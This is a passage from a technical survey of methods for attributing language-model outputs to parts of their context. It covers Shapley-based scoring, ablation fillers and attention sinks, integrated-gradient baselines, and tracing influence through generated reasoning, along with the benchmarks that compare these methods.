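Nematov and colleagues tested these methods on 100 queries from Natural Questions, each with ten documents, five of which could contribute to the answer. They removed each possible pair of documents in turn to find the pair whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the response, then checked how many of those two documents each method ranked in its top two. Guessing would identify 20% of them on average.

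| Method | Runs | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Leave-one-out did worst on all three models, and using 32 random combinations of documents recovered most of the difference. The models are small, but the cause is probably overlap among the relevant documents, which doesn't depend on model size. Even exact Shapley values missed at least a fifth of the documents. Shapley values average over every subset, whereas the test measures only the effect of removing two documents from the full set.

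Nematov and colleagues also wrote questions about invented places and people, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. For one question, two documents described the same greeting in different words. The document that came first scored higher, and swapping the documents swapped the scores. They call this position bias. But each time, the model's wording also closely followed the document that came first. The higher score for that document therefore seems right, and the bias may lie in the model rather than in the attribution method.

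Other questions needed two steps, such as finding the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document identified the actor as Lyra Vael, and another gave her salary. Every method favoured the salary document, whichever document came first, and this held on average for all three models. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the linking document, because the answer logically needs both.

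The model may not have needed both documents, though. The salary document contains both the actor's name and the figure, so it could make the response likely even without the link. Suppose the linking document alone adds 1 to the log-probability of the response, the salary document alone adds 8, and the two together add 10. Their Shapley values are then 1.5 and 8.5, which are accurate for this model. Anyone who expects equal scores is assuming that the model reasons as a person would. The birth-date sentence in the Ratata example also names Scocco, so the same explanation may apply there.

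### Paying publishers

Patel and colleagues avoid rerunning the model that wrote the answer by having another model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the weighted sum, over all points, of the best rating in the set for each point. With this rule, exact Shapley values take little computation. If two sources support a point with ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, they split the first 0.6 equally and the better source keeps the remaining 0.3, so they receive 0.6 and 0.3.

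On 100 MuSiQue questions with six sources each, MaxShapley's top sources had an overlap of 0.88 (1 is perfect) with the ones people had marked as relevant. It used 5.4% as many tokens as computing exact Shapley values by rerunning the model. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement.

The ratings measure support, however, so they don't show whether the model used a source. The rule also handles repeated evidence better than evidence that is needed jointly. If two sources prove a point together but neither supports it well alone, the rule counts only the higher of their two low ratings.

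### From paragraphs to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that reduces the number of runs by scoring paragraphs or sentences first. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. For a context of 50 sentences with 20 words each, deleting every word separately would take 1,000 runs. Deleting each sentence and then each word of the top three would take 110, for 50 sentences plus 60 words.

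Large pieces help when both copies of a fact are in the same paragraph, because deleting the paragraph removes both. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs can score low, and MExGen then doesn't split them into smaller pieces to score.

MExGen can use leave-one-out or methods that remove several pieces at once. One of these, C-LIME, fits a linear model using about five or ten runs per piece, but removes only a few pieces in each run. Fifty sentences form 1,225 pairs, so if C-LIME removed two sentences at a time, it would most likely never remove a particular pair in 500 runs, whereas ContextCite removes each pair in about a quarter of its runs. Another method, L-SHAP, removes only pieces near the one it is scoring, so it would miss a copy in a distant document.

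Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the output changed as they removed the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about single paragraphs, the results for Llama-3-8B were 57.0 for L-SHAP, 56.4 for C-LIME and 54.9 for leave-one-out. On news summaries the differences were mostly smaller. Scoring one piece at a time therefore seems adequate for a single passage, which rarely states a fact twice. The small gap is weaker evidence about retrieved documents, because C-LIME and L-SHAP would also miss most repetition between distant parts of the text.

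### Scoring the combination itself

A score for each piece can't distinguish repetition from joint need unless something else measures the interaction. For two documents, the interaction is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

It is −1 when either document is enough and +1 when the model needs both.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for such interactions among as many as 1,000 pieces. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and uses an error-correcting code to choose which pieces to mask, so it can identify those combinations without testing every one. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than scores for single pieces did.

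This takes many more runs than leave-one-out. With the published settings, 128 sentences require roughly 27,000 runs. The follow-up *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer. Testing every pair in a 94-sentence context would take 4,371 runs. If leave-one-out results are already available and two particular sentences seem to repeat each other, testing that pair takes only one more run, with both deleted.

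## Blanked tokens, deleted sentences and attention sinks

Deleting two sentences together can reveal that they repeat each other, but like every ablation, it changes more than the facts in the prompt. The altered prompt may be shorter, contain a pronoun that refers to nothing, or include embeddings that never occurred in training. Any of these can shift the output, and leave-one-out and JSD scores attribute the whole shift to the missing text.

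### Side effects of removal

Deleting a sentence moves all the later text closer to the text before the gap, and it can also break references. Suppose a context reads "Ada Moss founded the firm in Leeds. She moved it to York in 1920." Without the first sentence, "she" and "it" refer to nothing, so the model also can't connect the second sentence to a question about Moss. The first sentence arguably deserves a high score because the second depends on it, but the score then measures more than the first sentence's own facts.

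*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* points out that when tokens are hidden from the attention layers instead of deleted, the remaining tokens keep their positions. Overwriting each token with a filler also preserves positions, but the filler can have effects of its own. For example, a zero vector, which is not the embedding of any token, isn't inert in Llama models. It produces a zero query in the first attention step, which gives every earlier position the same weight, so the blanked position receives an average of the preceding text.

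The other common filler is the padding token, which software adds to short prompts so that it can process them together with longer ones. Normally the software hides padding from the attention layers, so the model never learns to treat it as a blank. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) left it visible and put up to 128 padding tokens in front of the prompt. With four or more, the responses of both Llama 2 models and a small early Qwen model became much worse. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B gave a sensible answer with four padding tokens, an empty one with eight, and a jumble of word fragments and digits with 16. The early Gemma models' responses hardly changed.

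Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural altered inputs are. They used several attribution methods to pick the most important 10% to 50% of the tokens in sentences from film reviews. They then removed those tokens in different ways. An altered sentence counted as out of distribution if Gemma-2b gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the range over three attribution methods.

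| Way of removing tokens | Instruction-tuned model (% out of distribution) | Model fine-tuned on the reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or unknown-word token | 93–100 | 0–2 |
| Hiding tokens from attention | 63–81 | 0–0.1 |
| Deleting tokens | 20–81 | 0.3–2 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 1–11 | 0.4–2 |

The instruction-tuned column matters more here, since most people use general-purpose assistants. On that model, which attribution methods performed best also depended on the kind of removal, but was largely consistent across three rewriting models. However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the rewriting model may change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut. Deleting a whole sentence, as ARC-JSD does, usually leaves more natural text than deleting scattered words, so these figures probably overstate the problem for ARC-JSD.

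### Zero vectors against padding

Liu and colleagues tested their Jacobian Scopes with both fillers, first zero vectors and then padding tokens that remained visible to the attention layers. They ranked the tokens of each prompt, overwrote the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and measured how much log-probability the correct next token lost. They summarised this loss as AOPC, where a more negative value means a larger loss. The table compares Fisher Scope with a random ranking on LAMBADA.

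| Model | Fisher, zero vectors | Random, zero vectors | Fisher, padding | Random, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.17 | −0.23 | −1.37 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.41 | −0.29 | −1.86 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.81 | −0.29 | −0.52 | −0.25 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.67 | −0.42 | −0.80 | −0.63 |

Fisher Scope's token scores don't depend on the filler, so it picked the same tokens in both runs. Both fillers erase those tokens completely, so the missing information is also the same. Yet on Gemma-3 4B the AOPC goes from −1.81 to −0.52, so most of the difference must come from the filler's effect on the model. −0.52 isn't necessarily the true effect of the missing information, because padding may also distort the output.

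When tokens are replaced with zero vectors, Fisher Scope's lead over the random ranking is largest on Gemma-3 4B, at 1.52. With padding instead, its lead on Gemma is 0.27, far smaller than on LLaMA and Qwen. An AOPC from a single filler is therefore poor evidence of a method's faithfulness, and comparing AOPC between models is even riskier.

Comparisons between methods on the same model are more reliable, but not always. On LLaMA and Qwen, the best Scope still beat the older gradient methods after the switch to padding. On Gemma-3 1B, all five attribution methods scored −0.80 or −0.81 on LAMBADA with padding, compared with −0.63 for random ranking. All five still found tokens that mattered more than average, but the test could no longer distinguish between the methods. Liu and colleagues correctly report that a Scope had the best or tied-best mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset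 under padding, but a tie like this one isn't evidence that the Scopes are more faithful.

The choice of padding token may matter too. Liu and colleagues avoided tokens that mark the start or end of a text because these can themselves attract attention, but Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token. In the middle of a passage, it may lead the model to treat everything before it as a different document, which would increase the loss for reasons unrelated to the missing words.

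### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention although it carries little information. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special start marker. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the start marker.

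Sinks exist because the weights in an attention head must add up to 1, even when no token is useful to the head. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector (the information that attention passes on) is very short, so the head adds almost nothing. The first token suits this role because it can't attend to any later token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that attention never updates the first token, while every later position can attend to it. The sink need not be a special marker, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), so an ordinary first word can become the sink in a prompt without one.

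A sink can have a high gradient score without contributing any content. An attention head outputs the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ of the value vectors, so changing $v_j$ moves the output by $\alpha_j$ times the change. If the start marker has a weight of 0.8 and "wings" has 0.05, a change to the start marker's value vector moves the output 16 times as far as the same change to the value vector of "wings", even if the marker's vector is close to zero. Other steps in the network can dampen this effect, so sinks don't dominate every saliency map. But Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores of some early numbers in their random-walk forecasts to a sink.

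Early tokens also have more routes to the prediction, because each token can influence only itself and later positions. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper bound on a token's influence that multiplies the attention weights along each route and sums the products. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how a small change to the token's representation would alter them.

Attention sinks also cause problems for ablation. Suppose a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.8 and two words 0.12 and 0.08. Deleting the marker raises the words' weights to 0.6 and 0.4, five times their previous values. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that removing the initial tokens badly damages a model for this reason. Barbero and colleagues also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the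 network when they had removed the start marker. Attribution software should therefore keep the start marker when it deletes text, and ignore the marker's own score.

### The path from an all-zero prompt

Sinks may also explain why integrated gradients often do poorly on language models when the baseline is all zeros. In the earlier example about a person's politics, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary gradient saliency highlighted "Columbia", while integrated gradients gave the earliest tokens such high scores that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

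To find out why, they plotted the gradients at different points on the line from the baseline to the real prompt. At the real prompt, where $\alpha = 1$, these are the ordinary gradients. At about $\alpha = 0.01$, where the embeddings are a hundredth of their full length, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first positions, and fell off roughly exponentially after them. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The large gradients near $\alpha = 0$ are probably due in part to normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size before each attention step. A change of a given size alters the rescaled vector much more when the embedding is tiny than when it is full length.

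A few such points can dominate the average. Suppose that with 20 points, the first token's gradient is 40 at the first point, 10 at the second and 0.5 at the other 18, while the gradient of "Columbia" is 2 throughout. At the real prompt, "Columbia" has four times the gradient of the first token, but its average is 2 and the first token's is 2.95. If their embeddings are equally long, integrated gradients therefore rank the first token higher.

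This diagnosis is convincing for the example, but two choices in the tests may have made integrated gradients look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues used 20 points, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient, and didn't report whether the scores added up to the right total. They also scored each token by the length of its vector of component scores, although completeness applies only to the sum of those scores.

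Integrated gradients did best on German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B when tokens were replaced with zero vectors. Their AOPC was −1.34, compared with −1.20 for Fisher Scope, a statistically significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible, since only one in six of Gemma-3's attention layers covers the whole prompt. But with padding, integrated gradients scored −0.42, and Temperature Scope, which had been the worst method apart from random ranking, came first with −0.48. Integrated gradients from zero estimate the effect of setting embeddings to zero, so a test that does this may favour them. That can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't come first in any of the other 11 settings with zero vectors.

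Doubts about the zero baseline are older than these models. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) suggested that it might explain why integrated gradients showed no clear pattern on text. For models trained to fill in masked words, the mask token is a better baseline. The baseline output should be near zero, and on inputs of up to 100 tokens, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) notes that an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to that of a real word. Most current language models have no trained mask token, though, so they need another way to represent missing text.

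### Likely substitutes

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace tokens with other plausible tokens instead of blanks. The method starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Pick 30% of the context tokens at random.
2. Replace them with predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words.
3. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others in proportion to the fall, or do the reverse if the probability rose.

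It stops when the target stays among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

ReAGent assumes that a likely substitute removes the original information without adding any, but either part of this assumption can be false. Given "a mosquito has a pair of" followed by a blank, RoBERTa may well predict "wings", so the replacement removes nothing. If RoBERTa replaces "two" with "four" in a passage that states the answer, the model being explained may answer "four". The drop in the probability of "two" then measures the effect of contradicting the original information, which can be larger than the effect of removing it.

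Zhao and Shan's comparison doesn't show that plausible substitutes make the scores more faithful. Soft-NC was higher on all six models when they used random vocabulary tokens instead of RoBERTa's predictions, for example 5.58 instead of 2.27 on the smallest GPT-2. RoBERTa's substitutes were clearly better only in speed, taking 244 steps on that model instead of about 4,000, but the longer run gave the random version far more data to average. Soft-NC also sets random components of the embeddings to zero, so it tests the scores on the kind of unnatural input that ReAGent is designed to avoid.

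### Averaging over every possible token

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* defines a missing token as an unknown one. Let $X$ be the prompt and $X^{(v)}$ the same prompt with token $v$ at position $i$. The score of the original token is

$$A_i = \log p(R \mid X) - \log \sum_v w_v\, p(R \mid X^{(v)}),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight $w_v$ is the probability that $v$ belongs at that position, given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so the method uses Bayes' rule: $w_v$ is proportional to the probability of $v$ after the preceding text, times the probability of the following text given $v$.

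Suppose that only "wings", "legs" and "eyes" fit at some position, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the probability of the response "two" is 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, respectively. The weighted average is 0.785, so the score of "wings" is $\ln(0.95/0.785)$, or 0.19 nats. No prompt in this calculation contains a blank, and unlikely substitutes have almost no weight.

Because the sum includes the original token, $A_i$ can't exceed $-\log$ of that token's own weight. For "wings" this limit is 0.36 nats, however much the response depends on the word. If the surrounding text makes a token certain, its score can't be above zero. This is reasonable if influence means information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply, but it makes repeated facts look unimportant, much as leave-one-out does. When a tokeniser splits a name into fragments, all of them can also score low, because each is easy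 to guess from the others.

The method also relies on the model assigning sensible probabilities to prompts. Assistants may be less reliable at this, since their later training focuses on responses. The method is very slow, because a 50-token prompt with Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens takes some 7.6 million runs. Averaging out a whole sentence would mean summing over every possible sentence of that length. The paper suggests keeping only the most likely substitutes. Its tests covered seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, too few to show whether the scores are more faithful than those of faster methods.

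### A masked prompt as the baseline

Diffusion language models fill in mask tokens over many steps, so a masked position is an ordinary input for them. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) therefore uses a masked prompt as the baseline for integrated gradients, computed on activations inside the network. At a chosen layer and step, the method records the activations $a$ with the real prompt, then the activations $a'$ with the prompt masked and the tokens generated so far unchanged. It then integrates the gradients of the generated text's log-probability along the line from $a'$ to $a$.

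In one example, the model had to decide whether "channel" had the same meaning in two sentences, and correctly answered yes. The two occurrences of "channel" and the content words around them had the highest scores. "France" counted against the answer in the lowest layers and in favour of it from the middle layers on. This example only illustrates the method, because Aswal and Hudelot chose it for its clarity and used a small model adapted from GPT-2.

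The model can reach the states at both ends of the line, unlike an all-zero prompt, but the points between them are still mixtures that need not correspond to any text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes its path from the mask embedding to the real token as a path of states seen in training, but training covers the two ends and not necessarily the points between them. Masking does not rule out sinks either. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that a few tokens also receive most of the attention in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model.

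When scores are computed inside the network, the scores of all positions add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. But above the first layers, the positions of the generated tokens also hold information from the prompt, so they receive part of this effect. The scores of the prompt tokens alone can therefore add up to much less than the total.

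## Long responses and influence through the model's own words

In ordinary language models too, attribution methods can credit generated tokens with influence that comes from the prompt. ARC-JSD, leave-one-out and the gradient methods all use teacher forcing, which keeps the original response fixed during scoring. When a method deletes part of the context, the model therefore still predicts each token using the earlier words of that response, including words it would not have written without the deleted text.

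### What follows from "Am"

In the shipyard response, Li and colleagues found that JSD was high at "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re", but not at "os", which completes "Amos". Suppose the sentence about the brothers raises the probability of "Am" from 0.01 to 0.90. If only one other token is possible, deleting the sentence gives a JSD of 0.72 bits at "Am". But "Am" stays in the response when the sentence is deleted, and "os" is easy to predict after "brothers Am". If the probability of "os" falls only from 0.99 to 0.95, the JSD there is 0.011 bits, although the model would hardly ever have written "Amos" without the sentence.

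The size of the gap varies. JSD was high at both "Ay" and "re", presumably because "Ay" could also begin "Ayers" or "Aylward", so the model still needed the passage to finish the name.

This matters mainly when someone asks about a later part of the response. For the whole response, "Am" is already enough to identify the right sentence. But if the response ended with "So the founders were Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", the model could predict that conclusion from its own first sentence. Deleting the passage would barely change the prediction, so a tool that explained only the conclusion would find no source.

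The leave-one-out score remains exact for a whole response, because the changes in log-probability at each token add up to the change for the full text. Here the log-probability falls by 6.49 bits at "Am" and 0.06 bits at "os", a total of 6.55 bits for "Amos".

Summed JSD has no such interpretation. In the guessing game with the coin, "Am" is 90 times as likely under one distribution as under the other, so anyone who has seen it can already guess the toss and learns little from later tokens. Adding up the per-token JSDs amounts to tossing a new coin for each token, so the sum can reach 1 bit per token, although the JSD between two distributions over whole responses can't exceed 1 bit. Per-token KL divergences do add up to the KL divergence between the distributions over whole responses, on average over responses the model draws with the full context.

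Gradients have the same gap. The gradient of the log-probability of "os" with respect to the context holds "Am" constant, because backpropagation can't pass through the choice of a token. The gradient still includes influence that passes through the hidden state at the position of "Am", but it leaves out the context's effect on which token is there. If the software also scores the response tokens, it attributes "os" to "Am" without tracing "Am" back to the context.

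### Combining the scores of many tokens

Suppose a response has 200 tokens. Deleting sentence A, which supplies a name, produces a JSD of 0.6 bits at one token and none elsewhere. Deleting sentence B produces only noise, 0.004 bits at every token. Deleting sentence C, which influences the style, produces 0.05 bits at each of 30 other tokens.

| Way of combining | A (name) | B (noise) | C (style) |
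|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0075 |
| Name token only | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0 |

The sum ranks the noise above the name because JSD is never negative, so noise can only accumulate. Averaging divides every score by 200, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It also makes the name's score depend on response length, since the same 0.6 bits would average 0.12 over five tokens. Keeping only the most context-sensitive tokens, as MIRAGE does, ranks the name first but discards the influence on style completely.

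Changes in log-probability can be positive or negative, so noise partly cancels when they are added up. If the score of each token fluctuates independently by about 0.05, the total over 200 tokens fluctuates by about 0.7, not 200 × 0.05 = 10. But real effects can cancel too. Suppose the response is "two wings and six legs", and a context phrase about three pairs of legs raises the log-probability of "six" by 0.8 and lowers that of "two" by 0.7. The phrase's total is 0.1, so it seems almost irrelevant.

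The gradient of the summed log-probability cancels in the same way. If a context token's gradients for two response tokens are (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.4, −0.1), their sum is zero, although each has a norm of 0.41. Adding the norms gives 0.82, but this takes a separate backward pass for each response token.

For responses of several tokens, Pramanik and colleagues define HETA's target as the summed log-probability of the response tokens. Their formula, however, adds up the HETA scores computed separately for each response token. These scores can't be negative, so they don't cancel, but their totals no longer divide the summed log-probability among the context tokens.

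Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used the summed log-probability to compare a model's answers with its explanations. Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions and then explained each answer. They attributed both texts to the words of the question and measured how well the two resulting word rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical. On one commonsense dataset, the average was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. They interpret low agreement as a sign that the explanations draw on different words than the answers did. Teacher forcing may be part of the reason, because the answer was already in the prompt when the model wrote each explanation, so question words that influenced the explanation through the answer would get little credit.

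### Tracing through written reasoning

The gap is probably largest in models that write long reasoning before answering. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several facts scattered through a long text, with and without written reasoning. They attributed the answers with AttnLRP, which passes scores backward through the network using modified gradient rules. The reasoning received about 80% of the total score, rising to over 90% as it got longer. The share of key input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with it. The ranking excluded generated tokens, so they can't have caused this fall by taking places in the top 10%.

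One remedy is to attribute the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the prompt. Suppose the answer gets 0.2 of its score directly from prompt sentence 1 and 0.8 from a reasoning step, and the step gets 0.25 of its score from sentence 1 and 0.75 from sentence 2. Sentence 1 then has a total influence of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. Sentence 2 has $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, all of it through the reasoning step, so measuring only direct influence would miss it.

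Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this for every path at once with a method called CAGE. They score each generated piece of text against everything before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of direct influences, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

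where each further power adds the paths with one more intermediate step.

They tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit, though equal credit is again a debatable standard. For Qwen3-8B, CAGE raised this share from 0.23 to 0.43 when the direct scores came from ablation, but left it at 0.58 when they came from integrated gradients.

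Pan and colleagues propose a faster method, FlashTrace, which scores a whole span of text in one pass. The first pass attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning. The second does the same for the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. If the first pass assigns 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second assigns 40% of the reasoning's share to the prompt, the prompt's total score is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$. The other 0.54 remains in the reasoning unless there are more passes. They used only one recursive pass in their main tests.

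In a test where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 70% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 21% for AttnLRP. But when *DeltaTrace* repeated the test on the same 100 examples, the figures were 72% for FlashTrace and 83% for AttnLRP, even though FlashTrace now used three recursive passes. The repeat ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage, which may partly explain the different result. The advantage of recursion on this task seems to depend on the set-up.

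Both recursive methods also assume that earlier text fully explains each step. If the model uses a fact learned in training, the shares still add up to 1, so some of the credit for that fact wrongly goes to the earlier text. In CAGE, Walker and Ewetz also set negative scores to zero because passing them along many paths makes the totals unstable. As a result, the explanation omits sentences that made a reasoning step less likely.

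*DeltaTrace* avoids recursion by treating the reasoning and the answer as a single target, so influence on the reasoning counts too. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the chosen tokens masked, and measures the change in the log-probability of the full response. It then works backward through the network, replacing the derivative at each operation with the slope between the two runs. Each masked token gets a signed share of the measured change, and the shares add up to the whole change.

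On mathematics problems, the response's log-probability fell faster when tokens were masked in *DeltaTrace*'s order than in FlashTrace's. On average, 23% of the masking effect remained to be lost, against 35% for FlashTrace. The test favours *DeltaTrace* because the method divides up the same quantity that the test measures. Explaining the whole response together also doesn't isolate what the final answer depended on. If a sentence in the prompt led the model into a long line of reasoning that it later abandoned, that sentence can score highly even though the answer didn't depend on it.

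### An insurance refund

Agents call tools and act over many turns, so they produce more intermediate text. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) found that attribution was harder when other steps came between a cause and the behaviour it produced.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Attributing this claim in one pass gave the highest score to a tool's confirmation that the booking had been cancelled, though the confirmation didn't mention insurance. The paper's recursive method, also called Tokengeist, traced the claim back to the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's message giving a health reason for cancelling.

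On a set of airline and retail conversations, recursion raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scores. Returning more turns would by itself raise this share, but a measure that penalises wrong links also improved. With a score based only on text similarity, which doesn't use the model's internals, recursion raised the share from 40% to 77%. Language models also wrote the reference answers. The results therefore show that recursion finds plausible sources, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't measure whether these sources match the model's internal causes.

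### Rescoring or regenerating

Letting the model write a new response after the deletion captures influence through its own words more directly. Suppose the prompt is "A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs are in three boxes?" and the model writes "12 times 3 is 36" and then answers "36". If we delete the first sentence of the prompt but keep the model's reasoning, the probability of the final "36" may stay at 0.99. If the model starts again without that sentence, it might answer "36" only 5% of the time. Rescoring measures the sentence's effect on the answer with the reasoning held fixed, so it misses the effect the sentence has by changing the reasoning, which regenerating includes.

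In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used regeneration to find which sentences mattered in a model's own reasoning. They studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they left out continuations that began with a sentence similar in meaning to the original. They then compared the two sets' distributions of final answers using KL divergence.

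Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. When the researchers instead cut off the reasoning after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, calculations had the most influence. The difference makes sense because a model that has a plan will usually do the calculation even if one attempt at it is removed. Forcing an early answer also misses the influence of steps that only help later.

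*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) makes the same objection and uses integrated gradients instead. But integrated gradients don't let an early segment change the words of a later one, so they solve only part of the problem.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a form of rescoring. They blocked attention to one sentence, kept the text fixed and measured the KL divergence at later sentences. This divergence had a correlation of only 0.20 with the effects found by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, but the correlation is too weak for rescoring to replace resampling.

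Regenerating responses takes much more compute than rescoring them. Rescoring processes all the tokens of a response in parallel, while generation produces them one at a time and needs many samples. For a prompt of 50 sentences and responses of 4,200 tokens, about the average in *Thought Anchors*, drawing 100 samples per deletion means generating 21 million tokens. Rescoring takes 50 passes over the original response, or 210,000 response tokens.

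Even 100 samples leave considerable noise. If the model gives a certain answer half the time, the difference in that answer's frequency between two sets of 100 samples has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Estimated divergences are also too high on average. With 20 equally likely answers, two sets of 100 samples from the same distribution have an average JSD of about 0.07 bits, more than three times Li and colleagues' cut-off. Always choosing the most likely token removes the sampling noise, but a tiny change can flip one early token and lead to a completely different response.

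New responses also can't be compared token by token, only by their final answers or meanings. In conversations, the user's later messages may no longer make sense after a new response. When Tang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the agent's turns in the airline and retail conversations, without deleting anything, they could score only 398 of the 3,099 original targets.

A compromise that takes less compute is to rescore the full response, including the reasoning, and regenerate only for the few sentences that rank highest. For three sentences, regeneration takes about 1.3 million tokens instead of 21 million, plus 100 samples with the full prompt for comparison.

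## How the methods compare in tests and what they cost

Researchers mostly test attribution scores in one of two ways, each of which favors certain methods. Ablation tests remove or blank the top-ranked text and measure how much the output changes. Label tests check whether the top-ranked text matches the text that people marked as evidence.

### What each kind of test favours

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define two ablation measures. One is the top-$k$ drop, which is how much the response's log-probability falls when the experimenter deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources. Leave-one-out always gets the best possible result with $k = 1$, because it ranks sources by how much deleting each one lowers the log-probability. It can still do badly with $k = 2$. Suppose sources A and B state the same fact and source C adds a detail. Deleting C alone lowers the log-probability by 0.5, deleting A or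 B alone lowers it by 0.1, and deleting A and B together lowers it by 3. Leave-one-out ranks C first and A or B second, so its top-2 drop is only about 0.6, while a method that ranks A and B first gets 3.

The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, uses random subsets of the sources. The experimenter adds up the scores of the sources in each subset, then checks whether these totals rank the subsets in the same order as the actual probabilities of the response. ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because it fits its weights to the same kind of data.

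Both measures put JSD at a disadvantage because they use only the log-probability of the response and ignore the other tokens the model might have chosen. A sentence that supports a different answer can have a high JSD, but deleting it raises the log-probability of the response, which counts as a negative drop. Gradient methods are also at a disadvantage because they don't use ablations. A good result in an ablation test is therefore stronger evidence for a gradient method than for leave-one-out.

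Label tests measure plausibility, so a search engine could score well on them without running the model. They can also penalise a contributive method for correctly identifying the text that drove the answer. If the model misread the phrase about three pairs of legs and answered "six", a method that ranked that phrase first would fail the test, because the label is on the phrase about wings.

### Small margins on AOPC

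Liu and colleagues compared their three Jacobian Scopes with input times gradient and integrated gradients. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, LAMBADA and German-to-English translation, with 1,000 passages from each. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the AOPC of the best Scope and the best older method passage by passage. The Scope did significantly better in ten combinations, integrated gradients did better in one, and the difference was inconclusive in the other.

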